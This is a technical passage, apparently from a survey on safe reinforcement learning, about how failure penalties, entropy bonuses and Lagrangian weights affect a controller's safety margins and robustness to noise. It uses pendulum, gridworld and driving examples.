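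$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta R}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward outside the kernel, and $V_{\min}$ is the best safe return from the worst viable state. ΔR is the highest reward for an unviable action minus the lowest reward for a viable one.

Above this threshold, every optimal policy is safe, and no safe policy has a higher return. Raising the penalty further doesn't change which policies are optimal, because an optimal policy never incurs it. Engineers who can't compute the formula can therefore check a penalty p by training once with p and once with 2p. If the behaviour changes by more than it does between seeds, either p was too low or the training isn't finding the optimum.

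The penalty threshold depends heavily on the reward. For a simulated satellite with a discount factor of 0.6, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was 1 point for being at the desired equilibrium. When the satellite earned 1 point for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111, because failure was already unavoidable from some of the rewarded states. The leaning pendulum's 40-degree target creates the same problem.

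Even so, the pendulum's penalty of 90 looks large enough without entropy. Holding the rod at the balance limit on the target's side loses a discounted total of about 8 points. A fall ends the episode, so it avoids at most that loss, and even if the fall takes 40 steps, discounting reduces the penalty only to 60.

The proof needs T to be finite, which is not strictly true of the pendulum because a rod at rest just past the balance angle can take arbitrarily long to fall. But each time the rod starts ten times closer to that angle, the fall takes only about 12 more steps, which weakens the penalty by about 12% at a discount factor of 0.99. This gap in the proof therefore probably does not matter here.

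#### Noise and permitted failures

The theorem also assumes noise-free dynamics and a constraint that permits no failures. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to noisy systems if there is a set of states from which the controller can withstand every possible disturbance. If no such set exists, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study random dynamics, where some failures may be unavoidable. They propose a penalty of about

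$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C},$$

where D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode and C is the smallest difference in failure probability between two policies. Noise tends to reduce C. If the safer policy fails only one percentage point less often, avoiding that extra risk is worth just 1% of the penalty, so the penalty has to be 100 times the reward at stake. In their grid experiment, the learned penalty did grow as the agent's moves became more random.

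For some rewards, a penalty smaller than the formula's still gives a safe policy, although their theorem states that it never does. For example, if the safe exit gives a reward of 1 and the unsafe one gives −0.5, the best policy takes the safe exit, even though the penalty required by the formula is 1. The formula is better read as a cautious estimate than as the exact minimum.

A penalty is also a poor way to permit a fixed number of failures. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example with one safe action worth 0 and one failing action worth 1 − 0.1p, where p is the penalty and the constraint allows the failing action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the failing action when p is below 10 and never takes it when p is above 10. At p = 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so no penalty makes the permitted 10% mixture the only optimal policy.

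### Adding entropy

With entropy, no finite penalty recovers the constrained solution exactly, because the softmax policy still takes unviable actions occasionally. Suppose that two actions are otherwise equal and one of them is unviable. To hold the bad one to 1%, its soft Q-value has to be lower by

$$\alpha \ln 99 \approx 4.6\,\alpha,$$

which is 0.46 at α = 0.1 and 4.6 at α = 1. If failure follows ten steps later and the discount is 0.95, the controller feels only 60% of the penalty. The penalty then has to be 0.77 or 7.7.

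A policy with a 1% chance of taking the bad action at each step fails in 87% of episodes if it faces the choice 200 times per episode. To fail in only 1% of episodes, it has to reduce that chance to about 0.005%, which requires a gap of 9.9α. This is only about twice the gap needed for 1% per step, because the probability falls exponentially as the gap grows.

Massiani and colleagues call a policy *δ-safe* if, in every viable state, it gives each unviable action a probability of at most δ. Theorem 2 of their 2025 paper covers systems with finitely many states and actions and no noise. For any temperature α > 0, any δ > 0 and any tolerance η > 0, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy

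- is δ-safe, and
- gives every viable action a probability within η of the one it has in the constrained solution.

The proof bounds the soft Q-values from both sides. A viable action is worth at least some constant $v_1$, whatever the penalty, because the controller can follow it with a safe policy. An unviable action is worth at most $u_1 + \alpha u_2 - p u_3$. Here $u_1$ bounds the future reward, $\alpha u_2$ bounds the future entropy bonus, and $u_3$ is the smallest share of the penalty that the controller can feel after leaving the kernel. Putting both bounds into the softmax shows that the policy is δ-safe if

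$$p > \frac{u_1 - v_1 + \alpha\,\big(u_2 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{u_3}.$$

As the penalty p grows, the unviable actions drop out of the equation for the soft Q-values, leaving the equation of the constrained problem. That equation has only one solution, so the penalized policy converges to the constrained one. The argument does not give an explicit value of p for a chosen η.

Under Corollary 2, the mode, which is the policy's most probable action, is safe when δ is small enough. With n actions, the mode has a probability of at least 1/n, so an unviable action with a probability below 1/n cannot be the mode. With four actions, keeping each unviable action below 25% is enough, so the mode can be safe even when the random policy often fails. The guarantee holds only without test noise and only for the exact optimum, which SAC approximates.

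### Why the penalty has to grow with the temperature

The softmax divides every difference in value by the temperature α, so at a higher temperature, the gap in value between safe and unsafe actions must be larger to keep the unsafe ones as unlikely. An agent can also get more entropy by failing than by staying safe. In the 2025 paper's cliff grid, an agent that falls off stays in the cliff forever, with all four actions available and no further penalty. It can choose among them completely at random, which an agent beside the cliff can't do safely.

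A simplified version of this grid has an exact answer. Three of the agent's four actions keep it beside the cliff, the fourth takes it over the edge, and the only reward is the penalty. With a discount of 0.95, holding the fatal action to 1% takes a penalty of 8.8α. Of this, 3.5α provides the gap in the softmax, and 5.3α cancels the extra entropy available after the fall. A penalty of 9 is therefore enough at α = 1. At α = 10, the agent takes the fatal action 22% of the time, nearly as often as if it chose at random. (The mode is still safe in this example, but only just.)

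In the calculations on the full grid, policies also became safer as the penalty rose and less safe as the temperature rose. Massiani and colleagues conclude that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

When failure ends the episode, the agent loses all its future entropy bonus. In the simplified grid this loss is 26α, so the agent would need no explicit penalty. The loss also grows automatically with the temperature. The pendulum and hopper episodes end at failure, which may be why one fixed penalty worked reasonably well at most temperatures. For the pendulum, a completely random policy would earn an entropy bonus of 139α, which at α = 1 is more than the penalty of 90.

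These are upper limits, and with continuous actions the effect can reverse. The entropy of a Gaussian policy is negative if its standard deviation is below about 0.24. If the controller would otherwise act that precisely for the rest of the episode, ending it early avoids the negative entropy terms in its objective. Negative task rewards have the same effect. Relying on early termination instead of a penalty would therefore be risky.

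### Long falls and earlier warnings

The penalty has to grow exponentially with the time between the fatal action and the failure. At a discount factor of 0.95, a delay of 10 steps multiplies the required penalty by 1.7, 50 steps by 13, and 100 steps by 169. The required penalty depends on the longest possible delay, so a system where the controller can postpone an inevitable failure needs a larger penalty than one that fails quickly.

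Applying the penalty earlier avoids much of this. The 2025 theorem holds for any penalty that is a *dynamic indicator*, meaning that from every viable state its expected discounted total is positive exactly when the policy is unsafe. Such a penalty never applies to a viable action, and it applies to every failing run at some point before the system leaves the failure set. The simplest example is a penalty for entering the failure set.

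For the pendulum, one could penalize the controller as soon as the rod is past 23.6 degrees and not moving back towards upright. If the rod is at rest at 25 degrees, this penalty comes about 25 steps before the fall. That makes it 29% stronger than a penalty given at the fall with a discount factor of 0.99, and 3.6 times as strong with 0.95. Penalizing every angle above 20 degrees would act earlier still, but it would also penalize viable states and so change the task.

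Such a rule requires some knowledge of the dynamics, which a controller can also learn. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, trained a model of the system and used it to simulate the next ten steps, so that the critic could see a coming failure before it happened. They charge a cost on every step after a failure, forever, and prove that it is large enough if it exceeds

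$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max},$$

where H is the longest delay before an unavoidable failure. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the total penalty is 10.6 at H = 10 and 173 at H = 100.

On four simulated robots, their method had far fewer failures than several model-free safe-learning methods, with similar or better returns. The safety proof assumes that the controller plans for the worst outcome its model allows. The practical version averages over several models instead, because planning for the worst case made the controller too cautious to explore well.

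### When the penalty is too large

A very large penalty can badly disrupt neural network training, even though in theory it would let a designer ignore the threshold. The pendulum's critic learns from batches of 256 stored steps by reducing its average squared error. If it has not yet learned to predict a fall, one fall with a penalty of 90 adds about 32 to that average. A penalty of 9,000 adds about 316,000, so the other 255 steps have little effect on the update.

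The network also tends to smooth out the sudden drop in value at the edge of the kernel. If this lowers the estimated value of a nearby viable state by 1% of the penalty, the error is 0.9 for a penalty of 90 and 90 for a penalty of 9,000. The second error is larger than the entire discounted cost of holding the rod upright, which is about 49. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when a network represents the policy or the values.

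Thomas et al. and Nangue Tasse et al. both found that larger penalties slowed learning. It is therefore sensible to set the penalty moderately above the threshold and raise it with the temperature. The 2025 experiments used the same penalty at all ten temperatures, so they can't show whether a larger one would have prevented some of the failures at α = 1.0.

### Adjusting the weight during training

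*Lagrangian methods* search for the weight automatically. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward and update λ as training proceeds:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu\,(J_c(\pi_k) - \xi)\big).$$

$J_c(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected cost, ξ is the budget, and μ is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the policy is over budget and can fall when it is under.

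The penalty weight λ lags behind the policy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ is a running sum of past violations, which makes its update a pure integral controller. When the policy first meets the safety limit, λ is still at its peak, so the policy becomes too cautious. The weight then falls until violations return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damp this oscillation by making λ also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbances from policy changes and noisy violation measurements, and report up to 74% fewer violations.

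A method can control the average cost and still produce some episodes with high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods during training on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. With the method of Stooke and colleagues, the average cost was 13.7, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 48 or more. Without any constraint, these figures were 19.9 and 52. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, averaged 0.2, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. Its task score was only slightly lower.

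If no failures are allowed, the budget is zero and λ can never fall. Without an entropy term, λ should rise past the finite threshold and stop once the failures stop. A softmax policy at a fixed temperature always fails occasionally, so λ keeps rising, though ever more slowly. The designer needs to cap λ or allow a small positive budget.

Some methods change how the charge depends on the budget:

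- *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalizes only the part of the expected cost above the budget. It proves that a fixed weight at least as large as the ideal λ gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. This avoids the all-or-nothing choice in the 10% example.
- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, start charging before the policy reaches its budget. With a budget of zero there is no room below the limit, and their formula reduces to an ordinary fixed penalty.
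- A network can learn a separate λ for each state, which allows a higher price near danger. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this amplifies the oscillations, because changing the price in one state also changes it in others.

### Too few failures to learn from

All of these methods learn how bad failure is from examples of it, and a safer policy produces fewer examples. If 1% of pendulum episodes end in a fall, a training run of 250,000 steps contains about 12 falls, and only one batch in 80 includes any. Real training runs contain more because early policies fall often, but those falls may start from states that the later policy rarely visits.

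Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the *safety paradox*. Their critic estimates how soon the current policy will violate its constraint. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the bound on this estimate's error grows as the policy becomes safer, because the time until a violation varies more. A larger bound doesn't prove that the error is larger. But in their experiments, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all of 14 tasks, and the controllers still had bursts of violations late in training.

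Their remedy is a second policy that tries to violate the constraint while staying close to the first one. Whenever violations become too rare, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the algorithm reweights this data to correct for the difference between the two policies. In most tasks, this gave about ten times as many violating samples. The critic's errors were clearly smaller in the four tasks where they were measured. The resulting controllers had the lowest average cost of the nine methods compared, and their return was very close to the highest.

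Yang and colleagues intend this method for simulators, where extra crashes do no damage. The second policy makes mistakes close to the controller's usual path, which is also where action noise would push the system. The method may therefore also help a controller in a noise test, but they didn't check this.

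## Why rewarding randomness keeps a policy away from its constraints

A large enough failure penalty keeps an undisturbed controller out of the failure set, but it doesn't create a safety margin. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy may run along the edge of the viability kernel, where a single wrong action makes failure unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues argue that the entropy bonus creates this margin, because a policy can't be very random where it has to avoid many of its actions.

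### The entropy available beside a cliff

Their main illustration is a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff, and the whole right-hand column is the target. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Every action outside the target carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. A move into the outer border leaves the agent where it is, but still counts as an available action. At the target, all four actions are available without penalty, and the agent stays there and keeps collecting the entropy reward.

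In the fenced version of the grid, moves into the cliff are unavailable, so no penalty is needed and only the effect of entropy remains. An agent beside the cliff has three actions instead of four. A safe policy can choose only among viable actions, and the entropy of a choice among n actions is at most ln n. If $n_V(x)$ is the number of viable actions in state x, every safe policy therefore satisfies

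$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) \le \ln n_V(x).$$

This limit is ln 4 = 1.39 in the open and ln 3 = 1.10 beside the cliff. At a temperature of α = 4, each step beside the cliff loses up to 4 × 0.288 = 1.15 in entropy bonus, which is more than the penalty for one extra step. Walking past all three cliff squares loses up to 3.45 before discounting. A path one row higher takes only one more step, because the agent can enter the target column at any height.

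The words "up to" matter here. If a softmax policy would have given an action the probability p, removing that action lowers the value of the state by

$$\alpha \ln\frac{1}{1-p},$$

with the other soft Q-values held fixed. This is 1.15 if p is 25%, but only 0.04 if p is 1%. At a low temperature the policy would hardly ever step towards the cliff anyway, so the fence costs it almost nothing and it has no reason to keep away.

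For the pendulum, the width of the range of viable torques takes the place of the number of actions. When the pendulum is upright and at rest, the range is 4 wide. When it is at rest at 23 degrees, the range is about 0.27 wide, which lowers the entropy limit by 2.7. Leaning that far raises the reward by about 0.40 per step, but the lost entropy, weighted by α, outweighs this gain once α exceeds roughly 0.15. This calculation uses upper limits on entropy, which a real policy may not reach, but it is consistent with the large improvement in the noise test between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2.

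### How the loss spreads backwards

The entropy bonus covers future steps as well as the current one, which gives the agent a reason to stay two squares away from the cliff. In the second row from the cliff, a move towards it has a lower value than a move away, so the agent makes that move less often. This bias slightly reduces the policy's entropy there, which slightly lowers the value of moving into that row from one row further out.

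We can calculate the effect exactly in a simplified case where the cliff is endlessly long, there is no target, and the agent maximises only discounted entropy. Far from the cliff, its total would be ln 4 / 0.05 = 27.7. The table shows how much of this total the agent loses by starting near the cliff, and how the best policy behaves there.

| Distance from the cliff | Total entropy lost | Chance of moving away | Chance of moving closer |
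|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 1.25 | 47% | 0% |
| 2 squares | 0.66 | 34% | 15% |
| 3 squares | 0.38 | 29% | 20% |
| 4 squares | 0.23 | 28% | 22% |

An agent that stayed beside the cliff forever would lose 5.8 in entropy. The best policy reduces this loss to 1.25 by moving away, but at α = 4 the remaining loss is still worth about five steps. Two squares from the cliff, the policy could choose equally among all four actions and have the full entropy of 1.39. It accepts 1.35 because moving away from the cliff more often leads to better squares. It still sometimes moves towards the cliff, because ruling out that move would lose more entropy now than it would save later.

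Discounting limits how far the effect reaches. Far from the cliff, each additional square reduces the loss by about 18% at a discount factor of 0.99, 37% at 0.95 and 62% at 0.8. At a discount factor of 0, the effect reaches only the squares beside the cliff. The safety margin therefore depends on both the temperature and the discount factor, so two controllers trained at the same temperature can keep different distances from the cliff.

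### What the gridworld policies did

Massiani and colleagues solved the fenced grid numerically at several temperatures α. As α rose, the path traced by the policy's most likely actions moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. At α = 4, the policy still went closer to the cliff than a policy that maximised entropy alone.

With entropy as the only objective, the policy pushed the agent towards the top corners. An agent on the right still headed for the target, but for an agent on the left, the policy's mode favoured the top-left corner. Bumping into a wall doesn't reduce entropy, so a corner far from the cliff is a good place to stay. The paper warns that at very high temperatures, the mode may never complete the task if every way to complete it is risky.

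The random policy behind that mode does complete the task. It gives every available action some probability, so it eventually reaches the target column and then stays there. The mode can remain in its corner forever because the soft Q-values are computed for an agent that keeps acting at random, which the deployed mode doesn't do. An engineer therefore has to check the task performance of the mode itself.

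The grid also shows why distance should help against noise. Suppose a random action replaces the chosen one on 10% of steps. An agent walking beside an unfenced cliff then has a 2.5% chance of falling on each step. An agent one row higher falls only after two downward errors, and it may be able to correct the first before the second occurs.

### G-learning found the same detour

The idea that randomness has a price near a cliff is older than this explanation of it. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced *G-learning*, a variant of Q-learning that charges the policy for departing from a simple random policy ρ. In the notation used here, the charge for each action is

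$$\alpha \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\rho(a \mid x)}.$$

If ρ is uniform over four actions, the average penalty is α times the difference between ln 4 and the policy's entropy. A policy that never takes one of the four actions has an average penalty of at least 0.288α, the same amount as before.

In a cliff world used to test G-learning, each step carried a penalty of 1, and a fall carried a penalty of 5 and sent the agent back to the start. During training, the agent took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning soon learned to walk along the edge and occasionally fell. G-learning kept further from the cliff, even further than Expected-SARSA.

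Fox and colleagues wanted faster learning rather than a robust final controller, so they lowered the temperature during training. They describe the preference for distant paths as a feature of the early stages. In the cliff experiment, however, the temperature had fallen only to 4 when the comparison ended at 250,000 steps. The whole comparison therefore ran at temperatures where a step beside the cliff carries a substantial penalty.

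Penalizing departures from a random policy ρ can have a different effect from rewarding entropy. Suppose an engineer blocks the fatal moves and makes ρ uniform over the remaining ones. Acting uniformly then incurs no penalty either beside the cliff or in the open, so the incentive to keep away from the cliff disappears. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, prove more generally that this relative form of entropy gives no preference for states with more available actions. An engineer who masks unsafe actions should therefore keep ρ uniform over all the original actions or use the ordinary entropy bonus.

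### S-robustness and the high-temperature limit

Massiani and colleagues use this argument to rank safe policies. Let $\bar S(x,\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of policy π's entropy from state x onwards. A safe policy π is *less S-robust* than another, π′, if $\bar S(x,\pi) \le \bar S(x,\pi')$ for every state x in the viability kernel.

Many pairs of policies can't be ranked, because each has more entropy than the other from some states. Corollary 1 of their paper shows that the optimal safe policies at different temperatures can always be ranked, and that the policy at the higher temperature is at least as S-robust.

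The proof is short. Take two temperatures α < α′, and let G and S be the return and cumulative entropy of the optimal policy at α, and G′ and S′ those of the optimal policy at α′. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

$$G + \alpha S \ge G' + \alpha S' \qquad\text{and}\qquad G' + \alpha' S' \ge G + \alpha' S.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (α′ − α)(S′ − S) ≥ 0, so S′ is at least as large as S. G is then at least as large as G′, by the first inequality. The extra entropy can therefore lower the return but never raise it, which matches the falling returns on the pendulum.

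Theorem 1 describes the limit. Let $Q_\alpha$ be the soft Q-values of the constrained problem at temperature α, and $Q_{\text{ent}}$ those of the problem with entropy as the only reward. Then

$$\max_{\text{viable } (x,a)} \left|\frac{1}{\alpha}Q_\alpha(x,a) - Q_{\text{ent}}(x,a)\right| \to 0 \quad\text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

Dividing the objective by the temperature α scales the rewards to r/α and leaves an entropy term that doesn't depend on α, so the rewards hardly matter at high temperatures. As α grows, the optimal policy converges to the one that maximises entropy alone, which is the other half of Corollary 1.

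The theorem doesn't give a rate for this, but the difference is at most $\max|r| / (\alpha(1-\gamma))$, because errors in the soft Q-values shrink by a factor of γ at each step of the recursion. For the cliff grid this bound is 20/α, which is 5 at α = 4, far too large to determine the policy, and 0.2 at α = 100. The theorem therefore explains the policy's behavior at very high temperatures, but is little help at the temperatures an engineer would normally use.

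Both results apply to exact solutions of the constrained problem. A SAC controller trained with a fixed penalty can differ from an exact solution, as some of the controllers trained at α = 1.0 apparently did.

### Why the entropy must be the policy's own

Counting the viable actions in each state that a policy visits would measure robustness more directly. Heim and colleagues define a safety measure Λ(x) as the number of viable actions in state x, or their volume if actions are continuous. The logarithm of Λ(x) is the entropy of a policy that chooses uniformly among the viable actions, so a designer could reward ln Λ(x) at every step instead of the policy's own entropy.

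Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample. From a state S1, one policy goes to S2 and another goes to S3. Under noise, either policy may end up in S4, a worse state, but the route through S2 gives more chances to avoid or delay this. S3 has an additional viable action, which leads to S4. Counting that action makes the two routes score the same, even though it only adds another way to reach S4.

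The count is misleading because it includes actions the policy would never take. If the score is instead the policy's own entropy, an action can raise the score only if the policy sometimes takes it, which exposes the policy to that action's consequences. A policy that goes through S2 can then score higher than any policy that goes through S3.

The same weakness affects a claim in the original paper. Heim and colleagues define a *safe level set* as the states with more than λ viable actions, and state that a system inside it can keep this level of safety indefinitely. This is true for λ = 0, by the definition of viability, but it doesn't follow for larger λ. For example, a state may have three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one. With λ = 2, the first state is in the safe level set, but the system must leave the set at the next step.

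Massiani and colleagues mention another possible repair, which is to calculate the long-run entropy of an agent that always chooses uniformly among viable actions, and then reward the policy for visiting states where this entropy is high. The drawback is that calculating this entropy is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

### From entropy to survival under noise

None of these theorems involves noise. Massiani and colleagues argue that the mode tends to avoid states where many actions are unavailable, so a random error in the states it does visit is less likely to pick a bad action. They leave a precise version of this argument to future work and rely on experiments to support the link to survival.

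S-robustness ranks safe policies by their randomness. An engineer deploys the mode of the trained policy, which is deterministic and has zero entropy except where actions tie, so it ranks among the least robust of all safe policies. The ranking applies to the random policy from training, and extending the result to the deployed policy requires a further argument.

Such an argument exists in one simple case. Suppose an agent chooses among finitely many actions for T steps in a system without noise, with no rewards and no discounting. The greatest possible total entropy from a state is then exactly ln N, where N is the number of T-step action sequences from that state that avoid failure. With four actions there are $4^T$ sequences, so $N/4^T$ is the probability that an agent acting uniformly at random survives all T steps. On the long cliff, 10 of the 16 two-step sequences are safe for an agent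 beside the edge, and 15 of the 16 are safe for an agent one square further from it.

The mode of the entropy-maximising policy picks the action that leaves the most safe sequences of later actions open. This is the safest choice if every later action is random. So if uniformly random actions replace any share β of the mode's actions, it survives at least as often as an agent that acts entirely at random. This guarantee is very weak, since a completely random controller would usually fail quickly, and it no longer holds once rewards and discounting are added.

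Massiani and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that the entropy bonus acts as *soft constraint tightening*. Robust control often plans with a stricter constraint than the real one, so that a disturbance must exceed the margin to cause a failure. The entropy bonus would do this probabilistically, by restricting the search to controllers that move away from the constraints with at least a given probability.

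A proof would identify "softly invariant sets". Each would be a part of the viability kernel where some robustly safe controller could stay forever and where the entropy-regularized policy stays with high probability. The policy couldn't be guaranteed to stay there, because it occasionally takes every viable action. Alternatively, they suggest finding a noise model that the modes can provably withstand.

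### What counting actions leaves out

The number of viable actions alone doesn't determine how much noise a controller can tolerate, because real noise doesn't replace the chosen action with every other action equally often. Suppose a controller picks a setting from 1 to 11, and noise can shift it by one. In state A the viable settings are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. In state B they are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. B has the higher entropy limit, 1.79 against 1.61, but a shift of one in B is always fatal. In A, a controller that picks 6 could tolerate a shift of two.

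The count also doesn't depend on how bad each error is. An unviable action counts the same whether it leads to failure on the next step or after a hundred, although in the second case someone may have time to switch the machine off. Identical actions are also counted separately. If the designer listed "up" twice in the cliff grid, the limit would be ln 5 in the open and ln 4 beside the top of the cliff, and the penalty for going there would fall from 0.288α to 0.223α.

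For many mechanical systems these objections may be less serious than they look, because the viable actions form a single range and a wider range leaves more room for error. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, compared two simple models of running, one with a straight spring for a leg and one with a bent, segmented leg. The action was the angle at which the leg landed. They calculated that some controller could still rule out a fall with errors in this angle of up to ±10.75 degrees for the straight leg and ±20 degrees for the segmented one.

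Both legs had the same set of viable states, but the segmented leg had a 36% larger set of viable state-action pairs. Comparing the sizes of these sets therefore ranks the legs correctly but greatly understates the 86% difference in their noise tolerance. Heim and Spröwitz also report that, for reasonable amounts of noise, designing a leg to maximise the viable set generally gave the same result as designing it for noise directly. Their study concerns robot design, not a trained policy, but it is the best evidence here that counting viable actions is a useful shortcut.

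### Agents that only keep their options open

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues study agents with no task. They propose a *maximum occupancy principle*, under which agents try to make their future actions and states as varied as possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as inverting the usual view, since rewards become a means of staying alive to explore. A dead agent has only one action available from then on, so these agents avoid death without being told to. They also avoid rooms that offer many actions but contain many fatal states.

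However, their cart-and-pole experiment shows that an agent rewarded for entropy is not necessarily cautious. An episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge of its track. An agent rewarded only for entropy swung the pole widely and used most of the track, which the researchers call "somewhat risky" behaviour. An agent that earned 1 point for each step it survived kept the pole nearly upright, as far as possible from failure.

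This is consistent with the table above, where the effect of the cliff fades within a few squares, because entropy gives the agent little incentive to seek more room once it has enough. The comparison used the random policy, not its mode, but it shows that a plain reward for survival can produce a wider margin than an entropy bonus, at least when the agent has nothing else to do.

The effect also depends on which randomness the designer rewards. In another version, the cart's motor sometimes failed to respond on the right half of the track. Agents rewarded only for varied actions spent less time there as the motor became less reliable. Agents that were also rewarded for unpredictable next states were drawn to that half, and their life expectancy could fall considerably. SAC's bonus covers only the actions, as it did for the first group.

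### Evidence from other tasks

Avoiding states with few viable actions is a bad strategy if the only good route passes through one. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* shows this with a choice between two states. In the first, the 10% of actions nearest the middle earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the second, every action earns −1. A precise controller does better in the first. But a policy restricted to a tenth of the action range has ln 10 ≈ 2.3 less entropy than one spread over the whole range, and at a temperature of 1 this outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. SAC learned to choose the second state, while PPO, which the paper uses to represent training without entropy maximisation, chose the first.

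The paper also proves that adding suitable intermediate states can make the entropy-regularized policy follow any distribution over actions in any chosen state, while leaving the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. No general guarantee of good performance is therefore possible, but the proof doesn't show that states that mislead the policy in this way are common.

In simulations with five seeds each, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At one critical moment, SAC let the vehicle drift further from its path, towards states where its later actions could be more random, while PPO braked and steered back. When the researchers switched off entropy's influence in states where it changed the action values a lot, SAC corrected most of these mistakes on the vehicle and the quadrotor.

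SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including Hopper, but the reason is not reassuring for safety. In one state the researchers examined during training, the entropy bonus favoured leaning forward, a risky move, over the more stable poses that the reward alone would have favoured. Leaning forward led to higher rewards later. These experiments don't use the failure penalties of Massiani and colleagues, and a large enough penalty would rule out some of the bad choices. The experiments still show that an entropy bonus can favour risk when failure is not penalised enough.

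The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (Polovina, 2025) offers more favourable evidence and counts failures directly. Polovina trained simulated cars with SAC at four fixed temperatures and with automatic tuning, using five seeds. The harder test had fewer lanes and more aggressive drivers than in training. The table gives the range of crash rates over four levels of traffic.

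| Temperature | Crash rate, more or less traffic only | Crash rate, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.12–0.22 | 0.64–0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.04–0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.10–0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Automatic | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.03 |

The pattern fits the argument about constraints, but the cars at 0.001 also learned slowly and earned the lowest rewards in training. Some of their crashes may reflect generally poor driving rather than a missing safety margin. The comparison between 0.2 and 0.9 is more useful because the cars at 0.2 had the best training rewards and still crashed more often in the harder test than those at 0.9. The disturbance was a change in traffic, so the thesis doesn't test action noise.

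Entropy may also help for reasons unrelated to constraints. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) found that entropy-regularized policies for chaotic systems were more robust to noisy observations, and related this to measures of the learned model's complexity. If entropy makes a network's responses smoother, that could explain some of the improvement on the pendulum and the hopper. To separate the explanations, one could apply the noise in states far from any constraint and check whether the high-temperature controllers still respond better.

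### Lowering the temperature during training

Engineers often start training at a high temperature so that the controller explores, then lower it to make the controller more precise. If the argument about constraints is right, lowering the temperature can remove the safety margin. As α approaches zero, training comes closer to maximising return alone, and the best policy may again walk along the cliff. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against lowering the temperature when robustness matters. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the return is robust only at relatively large temperatures.

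Lowering the temperature makes sense if the caution is only needed during training. Fox and colleagues designed G-learning to learn faster, and its early caution also led to fewer heavily penalized falls while the agent explored. If the aim is just to deploy a controller that doesn't act at random, the engineer can keep the temperature fixed and use the policy's most likely action. The controller will still prefer paths far from the constraints, because the soft Q-values include the entropy bonus.

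Automatic tuning, which holds the policy's entropy near a target, can lower the temperature, α, without the engineer deciding to. According to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), the default target is minus the number of action dimensions. That is −1 for the pendulum (a standard deviation of only about 0.09) and −3 for the hopper. If the policy is more random than the target, the algorithm lowers α, however small the safety margin becomes. The result is not always bad, since Polovina's automatically tuned cars were among the safest, but it depends on the temperature at which training ends.

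The pendulum and hopper controllers were each trained at a fixed temperature, so those tests can't show how quickly a controller loses its margin when the temperature falls. It might keep some of the margin for a while, or lose it within a few thousand updates. An engineer who wants to lower the temperature can save a copy of the controller first, then test the saved and updated versions on the same noise sequences.

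## Training with noise or against an adversary

An entropy bonus prepares a controller for noise indirectly, by keeping it away from states with few viable actions. An engineer can also disturb the actions directly during training, at random or with an adversary that searches for damaging errors. Whether this makes the controller more cautious depends partly on how the learning algorithm treats the disturbed actions.

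### SARSA and Q-learning on the cliff

In Sutton and Barto's textbook example, SARSA keeps away from the cliff while Q-learning walks along the edge. Massiani and colleagues adapted their cliff grid from this example. In the original, a row of ten cliff squares lies between the start and the goal. The penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top of the grid takes 17. During training, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value.

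The two learning rules differ in one term. Suppose the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and reaches state x′. The SARSA update is

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \mu\,\big[r + \gamma\,Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\big],$$

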